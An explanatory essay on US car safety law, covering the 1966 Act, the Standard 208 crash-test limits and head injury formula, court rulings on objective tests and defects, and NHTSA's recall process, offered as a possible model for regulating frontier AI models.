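# US Car Safety Standards and Recalls as a Model for AI Safety Law

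## What did Congress set up in 1966?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of cars, trucks and their equipment in the United States. It issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set out how new vehicles must perform. It also investigates vehicles already on the road and can order a recall, which requires the manufacturer to notify owners of a safety defect and fix it for free. Both powers go back to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The Act is a possible model for AI safety law, though it has gaps as well as strengths.

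### Car safety before 1966

For the first six decades of the automobile, the federal government mostly built roads and did not regulate vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017), most vehicle safety rules came from the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional association founded in 1905, and state governments often adopted its recommendations for brakes, headlamps and windshield wipers. The first federal vehicle laws were narrow. *Motor Vehicle Safety* (Canis, 2021) records that between 1962 and 1964 Congress passed one on brake fluid, one on seat belts and one on cars bought for the government's own fleet.

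Meanwhile, road deaths rose by about a third, from 37,965 in 1956 to 50,894 in 1966, according to the Congressional Research Service. Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell slightly, from 6.05 to 5.50, but Americans drove nearly 50% more miles. A 1959 federal report had forecast 51,000 deaths a year by 1975, and the country roughly reached that figure in 1966.

Most safety work in these years concentrated on the driver, whom campaigners called "the nut behind the wheel". The usual account blamed drivers for nine in ten crashes and split the rest between the vehicle and the road. The same 1959 report, which the Federal Highway Administration's *The Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2024) quotes at length, called this division "of doubtful validity". It argued that driver, vehicle and road interact in every crash, and that vehicle faults seldom appear in the statistics partly because the crash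 destroys the evidence. There was also little proof that the remedies aimed at drivers worked. Studies of driver training lacked proper controls, and the standard licence tests had little relation to safety. Even so, the report left the main effort to state and local authorities because it considered the federal government too remote to intervene directly.

Manufacturers had a commercial reason to prefer this focus on the driver. In 1956 Ford sold a car with extra safety features under the slogan "Lifeguard Design". It sold badly, and the industry dropped safety from its advertising, according to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history written for the Federal Highway Administration. The industry concluded that safety does not sell, though the sales of one model are weak evidence of what buyers will pay for. This belief also became part of the case for regulation, because if buyers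 will not pay for a safer car, a company that builds one takes on a cost its rivals avoid, and only a rule that binds all of them removes the disadvantage. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, lists the belief among the assumptions of 1966, along with the view that drivers' misbehaviour was intractable.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had worked as a consultant at the Labor Department, turned this into a public argument with his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. Its best-known target was the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors (GM) car whose rear end, Nader wrote, tended to break away and send the car out of control. The more lasting part of his argument was about what happens inside a car during a crash. A moment after the car hits something, the occupants hit its interior, in what is called the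 "second collision". How badly this injures them depends heavily on the car's design, such as whether the steering column gives way and the doors stay shut. Engineers can improve those features whatever caused the crash.

This was an effective answer to the statistic about drivers because, even if drivers do cause nine crashes in ten, the vehicle still has a large influence on who survives them. Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that even people who were drunk or looking out of the window should have "a second line of defense", and that the crashworthy car deserved priority because it was the element most under society's control.

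### How the Act passed

Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired that subcommittee, had opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965. They produced 1,600 pages of testimony and led directly to the bill that became the 1966 Act, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). GM's attempt to discredit Nader also helped the bill. Shortly before his book appeared, the company had hired an attorney, who engaged private detectives to find damaging material about him. They asked Nader's friends and relatives questions such as why he was unmarried. The press found out, and on 22 March 1966 GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader at a nationally televised hearing. The book became a bestseller. According to Weingroff, when the subcommittee's chief counsel learned that two men had followed Nader into a Senate building, he had concluded that a strong bill was almost certain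 to pass.

The bill that President Lyndon Johnson sent to Congress that March allowed the Secretary of Commerce to issue vehicle standards but did not require him to. Ribicoff objected, and the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the bill over the industry's opposition to make standards mandatory and set deadlines for them, according to a history of the Act by the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. *Safer-Car Legislation In U.S*, a press report of the time in the National Library of New Zealand, described the committee's version as aimed basically at the second collision.

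The Senate passed the bill by 76 votes to 0 on 24 June 1966. The House approved the final text by 365 to 0 on 31 August, and Johnson signed it on 9 September. In *Remarks at the Signing of the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*, Johnson (1966) presented the law as a way of catching up, pointing out that every other form of transport already came under federal safety standards and that food had since 1906. The trade paper *Automotive News* ran the headline "Tough safety law strips auto industry of freedom", but the Ford vice president who had represented the manufacturers at the hearings called the result "constructive legislation".

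### Standards first, recalls second

Congress intended the standards to be the main means of making cars safer. The Act required the Secretary to issue a first set by 31 January 1967, based on existing standards, and a new and revised set a year later. It defined a standard as a minimum level of performance that is practicable, meets the need for safety and provides objective criteria. Such a standard sets a result that the vehicle must achieve in a specified test and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. Congress also wrote the idea of the second collision into the Act by defining motor vehicle safety as protection against both unreasonable risk of accidents and unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents happen.

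Mashaw and Harfst describe the new agency's mandate as pushing companies into safety innovations that they would not have pursued by themselves, for every buyer, including those who could not afford optional extras. Cost was to be a secondary consideration. Once a federal standard was in force, no state could keep a different one for the same aspect of performance. Injured people could still sue a manufacturer that had complied with the standards. Penalties for violations were light, at no more than $1,000 for each vehicle and $400,000 for any related series of violations. At the maximum fine per vehicle, 400 cars would reach that limit.

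The Act also included recall authority, but Mashaw and Harfst write that Congress added it "almost as an afterthought". Reformers distrusted case-by-case enforcement, which they associated with slow and ineffective older agencies. They also understood that mechanical failure caused only a very small share of crashes, so even a perfect system for finding defects would not prevent most deaths.

The 1966 Act's defect provisions were limited. A manufacturer that found a safety defect had to write to buyers by certified mail, describing the defect, its risk and how to repair it. The Secretary could also find a defect and, after hearing the manufacturer's side, direct it to send the same letter. The manufacturer did not have to pay for the repair once a customer owned the car. The Association of Centers for the Study of Congress credits the Act with making manufacturers bear that cost, but the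 text does so only for vehicles that dealers had not yet sold. The manufacturer had to buy those vehicles back or supply sound parts for them.

The defect power was thin, but it covered risks that the standards could not. A standard applies in advance to every new vehicle of a given kind, but only to one aspect of its performance. The standards cover a relatively small part of a vehicle, as James Owens, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, explained around the start of 2021, and everything else still must not pose an unreasonable risk to safety. A company can therefore put an entirely new feature on the road even if no standard covers it, and NHTSA can still act if the feature turns out to be dangerous.

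### Self-certification

Under the Act, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government does not approve them before sale. Each manufacturer tests its vehicles and, once satisfied that they meet every applicable standard, attaches a permanent label certifying this to the driver's door frame. After cars go on sale, NHTSA buys a sample of new models from dealers, as an ordinary customer would, and tests them at its own facilities. If a model fails, the manufacturer faces a recall and penalties. The Act also prohibits issuing a false certificate when reasonable care would have revealed the error.

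The main alternative is prior approval, in which nobody may sell a product until an authority has cleared it. The United States regulates new medicines this way, and many other countries do the same for vehicles, calling it "type approval". Prior approval can stop a dangerous product before it hurts anyone, but it delays every product, and the regulator needs enough staff and expertise to judge each one. Self-certification removes the delay and much of the regulator's workload, but some faults are discovered only after customers are driving the cars.

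Owens credited the American system with leaving manufacturers room to develop airbags and electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, before any rule required them. As an official defending the agency's reluctance to regulate early, Owens had reason to stress that benefit. But the system also depends, as Owens stressed, on tests precise enough for anyone with the equipment to repeat. If the manufacturer and the agency could reasonably get different results from the same test, the certification label on the door would be little evidence that the car met the standard.

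### What Congress changed later

The Act created a National Traffic Safety Agency inside the Department of Commerce. It moved to the new Department of Transportation in 1967, and Congress gave it its present name in 1970. Three later laws matter most for how recalls work now:

- 1974: The Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974 required manufacturers to remedy safety defects and breaches of standards without charge, by repairing the vehicle, replacing it or refunding its price less depreciation. The duty covered vehicles up to eight years old.
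- 2000: After a much-publicised recall of Ford Explorers and their Firestone tyres, Congress required manufacturers to send NHTSA regular data on possible defects, injuries and deaths. These early warning reports let the agency open an investigation without waiting for owners to complain, as the Congressional Research Service explains.
- 2015: The Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act increased the penalties and brought rental fleets under the recall rules. It also introduced rewards for whistleblowers in the industry, who can receive a share of the penalties that their information helps the government to collect.

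The 1974 law made the largest difference to owners, because before it a manufacturer could warn them of a defect and still leave them to pay for the repair.

### The AI terms

A modern AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or other data and produces a response. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the responses improve by some measure. Engineers choose the data, the measure and the general structure, but they do not write the resulting behaviour as instructions, and they cannot reliably predict it by inspecting the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples.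 It can add a skill or change the model's manner, and it can also weaken the original developer's safeguards.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability. Its generality matters for the comparison with cars because the same model may draft contracts and write software, and its developer does not know in advance everything people will use it for.

Models also reach users in different ways. A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and users send it requests over a network, so the developer can change or withdraw it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, copy and fine-tune. People can then run the model on their own machines, and the developer has no reliable record of who has a copy and no way to change existing copies.

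Under the 1966 regime, a car standard needs a test that gives the same result no matter who runs it, and a recall needs an identifiable fault, a remedy and a way to get that remedy to the people who have the product. Each of these requirements is harder to meet for a frontier model, which is a set of weights whose behaviour no engineer specified.

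## How does a performance standard work, and what does it gain over a design rule?

A performance standard sets the result a product must achieve and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it, whereas a design rule prescribes the part, material or method. For brakes, a performance standard might set the maximum stopping distance from a given speed, while a design rule might require disc brakes of a certain size. FMVSS 208, which covers protecting occupants in a crash, is a good example of what it takes to write a performance standard.

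### The crash test in Standard 208

The test applies the idea of the second collision by measuring what happens to people inside the car. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* sets out the procedure. Engineers place a dummy in each front seat. In the main test, each is a Hybrid III, a dummy the size of an average man, with instruments in its head, neck, chest and upper legs. They then crash the car into a fixed, rigid barrier.

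With the dummies' belts fastened, a recent model must pass at any speed up to 56 km/h (35 mph) when it hits the barrier head-on. With the belts unfastened, it must pass at any speed from 32 to 40 km/h (20 to 25 mph), and at any angle up to 30 degrees from head-on. The instruments record for 300 milliseconds after impact, and the readings must stay within these limits:

| Part of the dummy | Measurement | Limit |
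|---|---|---|
| Head | Head injury criterion, over at most 15 milliseconds | 700 |
| Neck | Combined score for force and bending | 1.0 |
| Neck | Stretching force | 4,170 newtons |
| Neck | Compressing force | 4,000 newtons |
| Chest | Acceleration, ignoring peaks that total 3 milliseconds or less | 60 g |
| Chest | Movement of the breastbone towards the spine | 63 mm |
| Each upper leg | Force along the leg | 2,250 pounds (about 10,000 newtons) |

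The whole dummy must also stay inside the passenger compartment. Because the limits apply at every speed and angle in the range, passing one crash test does not prove that a model complies. The manufacturer needs good reason to believe that the car would pass at the other speeds and angles.

Engineers have many ways to meet these limits. They can make the front of the car crumple more gradually, change how the belt tightens, or let the steering column collapse. They can also trade one improvement against another.

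### The head injury formula

The head limit uses a formula called the head injury criterion (HIC), which combines how sharply the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC = max over t₁, t₂ of (t₂ − t₁) × [average acceleration between t₁ and t₂]^2.5

Time is in seconds and acceleration is in multiples of g, the acceleration of gravity. A computer calculates a result for every pair of times up to 15 milliseconds apart in the recording from the dummy's head and keeps the highest.

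Suppose the head undergoes a constant 60 g for 15 milliseconds. Raising 60 to the power of 2.5 gives about 27,900, and multiplying by 0.015 gives a score of about 418, which is below 700, so the car passes. At 80 g for the same time, the score is about 859, and the car fails. The acceleration is a third higher, but the exponent roughly doubles the score. The car can pass with a constant 15-millisecond pulse of up to just under 74 g. A shorter pulse can be stronger and still pass, since 100 g for 5 milliseconds scores 500.

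The standard also keeps an older version of the criterion, which covers periods of up to 36 milliseconds and has a limit of 1,000, for vehicles that fall under earlier requirements. The two versions can give opposite results. A constant acceleration of 60 g for 36 milliseconds scores about 1,004 on the older version and fails, but it scores 418 on the newer one and passes, because the newer version counts at most 15 milliseconds. Either score is a proxy for injury to a living person, and someone had to choose the formula, the time window and the limit.

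To calculate the combined neck score, engineers divide the force along the neck by one critical value and the bending moment by another, then add the results. At the maximum permitted stretching force of 4,170 newtons, the force contributes 0.61. The neck can then bend backwards with a moment of no more than about 52 newton-metres before the total exceeds the limit of 1. With no stretching force, the moment could reach 135 newton-metres. A test can therefore fail on a combination of force and moment that would pass if each had only its own limit.

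### Practicable, and meeting the need for safety

The Act requires every standard to be practicable, to meet the need for motor vehicle safety and to use objective terms. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave an early and detailed reading of these three tests in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), which concerned a previous version of Standard 208. That version would have required all new cars to have "passive" protection, which works without any action by the occupants, by August 1975. Manufacturers said only airbags could meet this requirement and challenged it on all three grounds.

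They argued that the practicability requirement let NHTSA demand only what existing devices could achieve. The court disagreed. A House committee had rejected an industry proposal to tie the standards to manufacturers' own pace of innovation, and had said that NHTSA must consider both technical ability and cost. The agency would have no need to consider technical ability if it could require only devices that already existed. NHTSA could therefore force companies to spend more on safety technology than they otherwise would, but it could not demand the impossible or set requirements that would put a manufacturer out of business.

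The Act lets NHTSA set a later effective date when a change is difficult, and the agency can postpone the date again if development goes slowly. It still does this, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a two-year delay in 2026.

On the need for safety, the manufacturers argued that belts protected people better than airbags, and they had impressive evidence. In a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents, nobody wearing a combined lap and shoulder belt died in a crash below 60 mph. But only 20 to 30% of American occupants used lap belts, and 1 to 5% used the combined type. The court found that each device had advantages in different crashes and left the choice to NHTSA. Low belt use was a sound reason to choose protection that did not depend on occupants buckling up.

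NHTSA must also consider whether a standard suits the type of vehicle. The 1972 version included a rollover test in which the dummy had to remain inside the car, and a soft-top convertible could not pass it. Congress had not intended the standards to eliminate convertibles, so the court sent that issue back to the agency.

### What "objective" requires

The manufacturers won their argument about objectivity. The Sixth Circuit held that a compliance test must produce identical results under identical conditions, follow a rational procedure, and rely on instrument readings rather than opinion. The requirements are this strict because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need some assurance that NHTSA's test results will agree with theirs.

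The dummy of the time could not provide that assurance. Its specification, written by the Society of Automotive Engineers, allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. It also allowed so much variation in the chest and head that two dummies could both meet the specification and give quite different readings. Identical cars could therefore pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

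NHTSA knew this, but it had described the dummy as the best available and promised to improve the specification later. Until then, it said it would not hold a failed test against a manufacturer whose own test had been sound if the dummies explained the difference. The court called this promise "illusory" because an official would still have to judge whether the manufacturer had tested properly and whether the dummies were to blame. Its ruling let NHTSA require companies to invent a safety device but not the instrument for measuring it. The court struck down the dummy requirement and told NHTSA to delay the passive protection rule until a reasonable time after issuing a better specification.

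Judge William Miller dissented on this point. In Miller's view, "objective" meant only that a standard must be measurable, and the limits on injury were measurable even if the dummy needed improvement. Miller also pointed out that the rule requiring the dummy to stay inside the car was checked by eye, so the majority's insistence on instruments would invalidate a clear requirement. Miller's larger complaint was that the ruling would indefinitely postpone a device that could save lives.

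Miller was right that precision has a drawback. The dummy ruling was one of several reasons that airbags became compulsory in every new passenger car only in September 1997. But a looser definition of the dummy would have made self-certification hard to operate, because a manufacturer could have tested carefully, passed, and still faced a recall over how a dummy's neck was built.

### Fair notice of the test

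Objectivity also requires the regulator to say in advance how it will run the test. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against an NHTSA recall in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998) because the agency had not done this. The case concerned Standard 210, which covers the anchorages that hold seat belts to the car. In the test, a machine pulls on the belt through a metal block shaped like a human pelvis. The force rises to 3,000 pounds over 30 seconds, and the anchorage must then hold for another ten seconds.

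The standard did not specify where on the seat to put the block. In November 1993 Chrysler tested its design with the block against the seat back, and it passed. In July 1995 a laboratory working for NHTSA tested a Chrysler Cirrus with the block further forward (by about four inches, according to a document NHTSA published). One rear anchorage failed after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds. Chrysler repeated the test with the block forward and got similar results, so the two sides disagreed only about whether the forward position was part of the standard.

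NHTSA ordered a recall of about 91,000 cars. It relied on a general notice from 1991, under which a car had to meet the strength requirement with the belt and other features at any adjustment. It also argued that Chrysler should have worked out the correct range of positions from a passage in Standard 208. The D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments and found that Chrysler could not reasonably have known what the agency required. The 1991 notice did not mention the block, and Standard 210 did not refer to the passage in Standard 208. NHTSA's own diagram of the test showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had itself run tests that way. Even in the test that the car failed, the block's height and angle were wrong for the range NHTSA was now defending.

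The court held that a recall costs a company money just as a fine does, so the company must have fair notice of what the standard requires. NHTSA had not claimed that the anchorages were a safety defect, and the ruling applied only to recalls for breaking a standard. The agency argued that an anchorage should hold in any position people might use. This was reasonable as engineering, but the requirement needed to be in the standard before Chrysler certified the cars.

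### Design rules inside performance standards

NHTSA based its first standards on existing specifications, and many, including Standard 208, were closer to design rules. According to the Sixth Circuit, the version of Standard 208 published in February 1967 was titled "Seat Belt Installation" and set requirements for fitting belts. NHTSA added the injury limits in the revision it began in 1969.

The current standard still combines performance requirements with design rules. Since September 1997 it has required an airbag for the driver and front passenger of every new passenger car, so a manufacturer that met all the injury limits with another device would still break the rule. Congress put a similar requirement into law in the U.S. Code's *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use*, under the heading "Inflatable Restraint Requirements". The standard even specifies the warning label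 on the sun visor, which must have a yellow heading, black text on a white background and a message area of at least 30 square centimetres.

Regulators can also favour one technology without requiring it. From September 1986, manufacturers had to fit automatic protection to a growing share of their cars, starting at 10%, and could use either airbags or belts that fastened themselves. But a car with automatic protection on both front seats counted as one and a half cars towards that share if the driver's side did not use a belt, which gave companies a reason to install airbags.

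Design rules have practical advantages. An inspector can check a label by looking at it, whereas checking a HIC score requires crashing a car. Uniformity can also be useful, as with warnings that drivers need to recognise in any vehicle. A performance standard also needs a design rule for its measuring equipment, so that different cars are tested in the same way. NHTSA noted in 1971 that it could legally specify the crash-test dummy's design with blueprints because the dummy was an instrument, not a product for sale. Today's Standard 208 identifies the dummy's chest instruments by the number of an engineering drawing.

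### What performance standards gain

Cary Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead set out the general case in *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003). A company that can choose its own means can look for the cheapest one that works, and can adopt a better one later without waiting for the regulator to rewrite the rule. A design rule ties every company to the technology the regulator knew about when writing it, even after something safer or cheaper comes along.

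The argument is persuasive, but Coglianese later cautioned in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) that it rests more on theory than on studies of how such rules have worked. A flexible standard also does not guarantee innovation. Mashaw and Harfst found that NHTSA's more recent standards have mostly spread technologies that manufacturers were already installing or planning to install.

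The claim about easier updating needs the most qualification. In *SAE Government/Industry Meeting*, a 2026 speech, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison praised performance targets for not locking in a technology, then gave examples of standards that do so by accident. The lighting standard requires lamps to meet its limits at 12.8 volts. A car with a 48-volt electrical system would therefore need a converter, which would add weight and cost without improving the lights. Braking tests assume that someone is pressing a pedal with a certain force, which makes little sense for a car designed without a pedal.

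The standard specifies the voltage because two laboratories could otherwise get different brightness readings from the same lamp. The test would then have the same weakness that led to the 1972 dummy's rejection. But the details that make a test repeatable also tie it to the products of its time, so making a test more precise can make it go out of date sooner.

Replacing those details is slow. According to Morrison, a new or revised rule takes seven years on average, from research to final text. Some changes are now under way. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards* announced work on the lighting rules, and Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported a proposal in June 2026 to drop the pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Test equipment needs updating too, and NHTSA's rule *Federal Motor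 Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* updates the list of child seats the agency uses to test airbags.

### What a test can miss

Testing is expensive, since every barrier crash destroys a car. Standard 208 includes belted and unbelted tests, and further tests with dummies that represent small women and children. A large manufacturer can spread these costs over many vehicles. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead noted that the freedom to choose how to meet a standard can be a burden for small firms, which may have to pay to find their own method when a design rule would have specified one.

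Manufacturers also have reason to concentrate on whatever the test measures. Improving a car's score usually makes the car safer, but not always, and a company can exploit the difference, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests. Standard 208 explicitly addresses a harmless version of this problem. Some airbag systems have sensors that distinguish people from dummies, so they would not work normally in a crash test. In that case, the manufacturer must give NHTSA the information and equipment to bypass the sensor.

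A more serious failure arose from the choice of dummy. For years the unbelted test used a dummy the size of an average man, at speeds up to 30 mph. An airbag that stops such a man has to inflate quickly and forcefully, and that force can injure or kill a child or small adult sitting close to it. An airbag could therefore meet every limit and still be dangerous to people the test did not represent. From March 1997 NHTSA offered an alternative to the unbelted barrier test that let manufacturers use less forceful airbags. In May 2000 it issued a rule that added dummies, procedures and injury limits to reduce airbag injuries, particularly to small women and young children.

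That rule did not remove the bias from the equipment. Morrison cited recent NHTSA research that compared men and women using 150 statistical models of crash injury, and women had a significantly higher risk in 26% of them. The existing small dummy matched a small woman's size but did not reflect the physical differences between men and women. In November 2025 NHTSA released the design of a new female dummy with more than 150 sensors, so that manufacturers could buy the dummy and begin testing. When Morrison spoke, the agency had not yet adopted it in any safety standard.

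## How does the regulator establish a defect and secure a recall?

NHTSA can order a recall when a vehicle violates a federal standard or has a safety-related defect. To prove a violation, the agency runs the test in the standard, as it did with Chrysler's seat belt anchorages. No such test exists for a defect, so the agency has to use other evidence to show that the vehicle has a fault and that the fault is dangerous. Most recalls are for defects. Of the 997 recalls in 2025, NHTSA (2026) counted 727 for defects and 270 for violations of standards.

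### The statutory definition

*Title 49* of the U.S. Code says that a defect "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. The D.C. Circuit has called this definition circular, but the word "performance" widens it. The Senate's version of the 1966 bill left that word out, and the Senate committee explained that it meant an error in design, manufacture or assembly. The House added "performance", so NHTSA can rely on how vehicles behave on the road without finding the mistake that an engineer or factory worker made.

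The defect must also relate to motor vehicle safety, meaning it must create an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, or of death or injury when they happen. That includes risks from vehicles nobody is driving, such as a parked car that could catch fire. Senator Warren Magnuson, who chaired the committee, said the word "unreasonable" was included in the hope that people would use some common sense. The courts have taken this to mean weighing safety against cost. Worn brake linings are dangerous, but linings that never wore out would be too expensive to require, so ordinary wear is not a defect.

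Neither definition refers to the standards, so the regulator can find a defect in a feature that no standard covers or in a vehicle that meets every standard. The limits on this power come mainly from three disputes between the government and General Motors, over a wheel, a steering part and a braking system.

### Broken wheels and foreseeable misuse

GM fitted an optional three-piece wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years, and some broke suddenly. The government collected sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 failures. GM accepted that many wheels had failed but blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with campers. It argued that a failure should count only if the owner had kept within the limits in the manual. The trial judge instead held that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever their cause.

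In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), which lawyers call *Wheels*, the D.C. Circuit rejected both positions. It held that a part is defective if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A significant number need only be more than minimal, and is not usually a large percentage of the parts sold. Whether the number is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail and how much safety depends on the part.

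For a part that should last as long as the vehicle, the government can make its initial case by showing the number of failures, without explaining their cause. The manufacturer can then try to prove that the failures resulted from gross and unforeseeable abuse by owners. For example, a wheel that collapsed under four times its specified load would not be defective if that load was also far more than anyone could realistically expect.

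GM's conduct made overloading easier to foresee. Depending on the tyres, these trucks could safely weigh between 5,500 and 6,700 pounds when loaded, but a plate fixed to every truck gave a maximum of 7,500. The loading chart in the manual had no entry for the wheels. A 1965 sales brochure showed one of the pickups carrying a camper and towing a boat. But some owners had loaded their trucks well beyond the plate's maximum, and one reported a total weight of 9,700 pounds. The court therefore sent the case back for a trial on GM's defence, so the government had not yet secured a recall, although it had won a favourable definition of a defect.

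### A steering failure with no recorded injuries

The next dispute was over whether defective pitman arms in GM's 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs posed an unreasonable risk. A pitman arm links the steering shaft to the parts that turn the front wheels, and if it breaks, the driver can no longer steer. GM had sold about six times as many replacement arms for those cars as for the model years on either side. On appeal, it did not contest that the arms were defective, but it denied that they posed such a risk.

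According to GM, the pitman arms broke only under heavy steering loads at low speed, as in parking, and nobody had reported a death or injury. Its expert predicted that the 40,000 or so cars still on the road would cause two injuries over the rest of their service lives, with less than a 1% chance of a death. The trial judge found this convincing. The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in a few sentences in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), known as *Pitman Arms*. It held that the replacement sales, the failures on the road and the resulting loss of control were enough to establish an unreasonable risk, and that the government did not have to count casualties.

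Low speed offered less protection than GM suggested. A professional driver tested a car with an arm that could be made to separate. When the arm separated during a 10 mph U-turn, the car crossed into the opposing lane two-thirds of a second later. Another government witness estimated that, even at 5 mph, a typical driver would take more than 1.6 seconds to start braking.

Judge Harold Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, dissented in part. He wanted a new trial at which GM could try to show that the arms failed only where losing the steering was harmless. But he distrusted GM's forecast, which relied on a lack of complaints when the company could have asked its dealers and customers what had happened. If the cars had been new, he would have enforced the order "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed".

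The same opinion distinguishes a systematic fault from the occasional bad car. Every factory produces some "lemons", and eliminating them would make cars prohibitively expensive. A recall is for a fault that recurs across a class of vehicles. NHTSA can show such a fault through an unusual failure rate or through tests in which the part fails under normal conditions.

### Complaints without an identified fault

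The government lost the third dispute, which was over GM's 1980 X-cars. Owners said the rear wheels locked too early under braking and sent the car into a spin. By February 1985 NHTSA had more than 4,000 complaints that it was ready to classify as probable cases. Twelve drivers testified at the trial, which took 113 court days, and another 41 gave depositions. GM's internal papers showed that its test drivers had reported lock-ups before production began, and that a company task force had advised against a delay even though nobody had explained the problem.

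In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988), the D.C. Circuit upheld the trial judge's ruling for GM. A sound wheel does not break in ordinary use, but any car can skid if the driver brakes too hard for the conditions or turns suddenly, or if the tyres are worn or the road slopes. NHTSA therefore had to show that the X-car's wheels locked in situations where a sound car's wheels would not. The drivers could not reliably judge this from their own experience.

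Physical tests did not support the government's case. GM and NHTSA together tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars. No test found a mechanical cause or reproduced the incidents that owners described, and the X-cars braked as well as their competitors or better. They also had lower accident rates than various rival models. The government reasonably replied that a rare braking problem might not show up in overall accident figures, but this did not prove that the X-cars had a defect.

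The number of complaints was weaker evidence than it looked, because NHTSA had helped generate them. In January 1983 the agency gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and about 53 million people saw it. GM and NHTSA received more skidding reports in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years. Before the broadcast they received 124 reports about the 611,651 cars still in dispute, or roughly one for every 4,900 cars.

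The court did not rule out using complaints to prove a defect, and it did not require NHTSA to supply an engineering explanation. But when the evidence is circumstantial, a judge may take the absence of an explanation into account. Mashaw and Harfst also conclude from the comparison with other cars that if the whole industry shares a weakness, NHTSA has to deal with it by writing a standard. The recall power is therefore least useful against a danger that competing products share.

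It is also hard to use when the driver's actions are part of the failure. NHTSA once had over 23,000 reports of Ford transmissions slipping from park into reverse, and it initially found that Fords did this far more often than other vehicles. It still settled without a recall, partly because it doubted it could prove a defect. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, NHTSA also closed one investigation after losing a federal appeal and three others because they resembled that case.

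### From complaint to repair

The wheels dispute illustrates the process well, although NHTSA has since formalised the stages. It began on 4 September 1968, when Ralph Nader wrote a letter to NHTSA's predecessor, the National Highway Safety Bureau, about an accident in which a broken wheel had led to injury.

Owners can now complain to NHTSA online, by telephone or by post, and Mashaw and Harfst put the number of complaints at more than 45,000 a year. NHTSA has said that its experts review every report and that no set number triggers an investigation. Staff consider how severe and how likely the hazard is, and how many vehicles it affects. Since the 2000 law, manufacturers have also had to file early warning reports every quarter. These contain information on deaths and injuries, totals for property damage claims, complaints and warranty claims, and reports from company staff who have looked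 into particular incidents. The agency searches these data for trends, so it may notice a problem that no single owner could recognise.

If NHTSA suspects a defect, it usually opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for its records. It can then close the case, accept a recall or move on to an engineering analysis. During that analysis, it tests parts, inspects vehicles and surveys owners, and it may ask other manufacturers about comparable models. In the investigation of GM's wheels, the company told the agency that its records showed 53 failures, and it blamed the loads that owners had carried. The agency's engineers believed they had found manufacturing flaws, and they calculated that 96% of the known failures had happened below the load the wheel was designed to withstand.

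NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* sets targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis. Older NHTSA training slides gave four and 12 months, respectively. A case that goes through both stages can now take more than two years and still meet both targets.

If the evidence still points to a defect, a panel of agency experts reviews it, and NHTSA sends the manufacturer a letter requesting a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA issues an initial decision, holds a public meeting and then issues a final decision with a recall order. GM refused. The agency heard its case on 30 September 1970 and issued the order on 4 November, 26 months after Nader's letter. GM went to court the same day.

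A manufacturer can still dispute an order in federal court, which hears the evidence afresh and requires the government to prove the defect. The wheels case was still awaiting trial in 1975. A settlement in October 1969 had given owners only a partial remedy, with GM offering free wheels for about 50,000 trucks with campers or other special bodies. By May 1974, GM had replaced about 66,000 of the 810,000 wheels it had fitted.

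A manufacturer that accepts there is a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA, with a chronology of how it reached that decision. It must write to owners within 60 days of the report. If the repair is not ready, it sends an interim warning and a second letter later. The letter must state plainly that a safety defect exists. GM had not done this in its 1969 letters to truck owners, which warned about overloading and implied that trucks without campers were safe.

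The manufacturer then provides the free remedy that Congress introduced in 1974. A 1973 Senate report had found that about 75% of owners responded when the manufacturer paid for the repair, compared with 7.6% in one case where GM refused to pay. In 2015 Congress extended the period for free repairs from 10 years to 15.

NHTSA can fine a company that reports a defect late, makes a misleading report or fails to carry out a recall properly. The 2015 law tripled the maximum penalty for a related series of violations from $35 million to $105 million. Manufacturers paid more than $85 million in fines for late reports between 2009 and 2014, and fines for reporting and recall failures came to $470 million in 2015. Settlements can also change how a company is run. Fiat Chrysler's July 2015 settlement imposed at least 30 obligations and put an independent monitor inside the company to oversee its handling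 of recalls.

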